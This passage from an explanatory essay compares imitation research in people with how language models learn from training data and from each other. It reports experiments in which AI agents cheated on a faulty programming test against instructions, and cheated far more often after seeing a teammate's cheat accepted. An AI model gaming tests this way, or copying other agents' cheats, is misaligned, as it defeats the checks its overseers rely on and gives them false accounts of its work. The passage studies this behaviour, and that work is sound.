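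This experiment used a separate training stage, in which the assistant wrote the stories at a user's request. One hundred stories would have little effect among the billions of documents in pretraining. The experiment still suggests that counting villainous robots in the training data is a crude way to estimate what a model will learn, because helpful human characters may influence an assistant more than robots that are nothing like it.

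A model that behaves better in one test may not behave better elsewhere. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Earlier, Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on situations like those in their tests. The models stopped misbehaving in those situations but did no better on separate audits.

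### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid studied a more immediate kind of imitation in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, and only code written to cheat could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

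Seven per cent of agents based on the main model cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent cheated. When the record showed only honest work, 4 per cent did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Children in Bandura's research copied an attack less when they had seen the attacker punished. Agents also copied cheating less when the record showed disapproval, but many still cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

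Vaid thinks an accepted cheat may act as permission and may also show agents a method they would not have found. There is evidence for both. Telling lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, without giving them an example to copy, raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. Showing agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

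These results do not show that training text can be self-fulfilling, because the models' weights did not change. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent). The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The effect could last if developers later trained a model on the accepted work, but Vaid did not test this.

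Models also differed greatly, so an example that nearly always spreads among agents built on one model may have no effect on agents built on another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this variation.

### Two bad inferences

Media effects in people are small on average, partly because the exposure studied is small. Someone who reads a nine-page story in a laboratory has decades of other experience, and the researcher controls only a few minutes of it. A developer controls everything a model learns from, so the small effects in people are poor evidence of what happens when 5 billion tokens of new text go into a training set.

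Comparing the sizes of effects in people and in language models can also mislead. Expressed as a correlation, the rise in harmful choices from 45 to 51 per cent is about 0.06, and the fall from 45 to 9 per cent is about 0.4. The first figure is almost the same as the average correlation between violent video games and aggression in long-term studies, but only by coincidence. The video-game figure describes differences among thousands of young people, whereas each model figure compares two trained models' answers to the same questions.

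An effect that is real in people does not necessarily occur in models. Imitation is among the best-supported findings about people, yet the documents about badly behaved AI did not increase harmful choices on questions without matching documents. A felony conviction seems to raise reoffending in some settings, but probably largely through employers and courts, which have no counterpart in pretraining. A failed replication in people also does not show that models are safe from a similar effect.

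Research on people is more useful for suggesting experiments on language models than for establishing how the models behave. The idea that people copy those who resemble them predicted which characters an assistant would take after, but researchers had to train models to test that prediction. Unlike with people, they can train many copies of a model that differ in only one respect, then repeat the whole process to see how much the results vary by chance. They have not yet repeated the pretraining experiment in this way.
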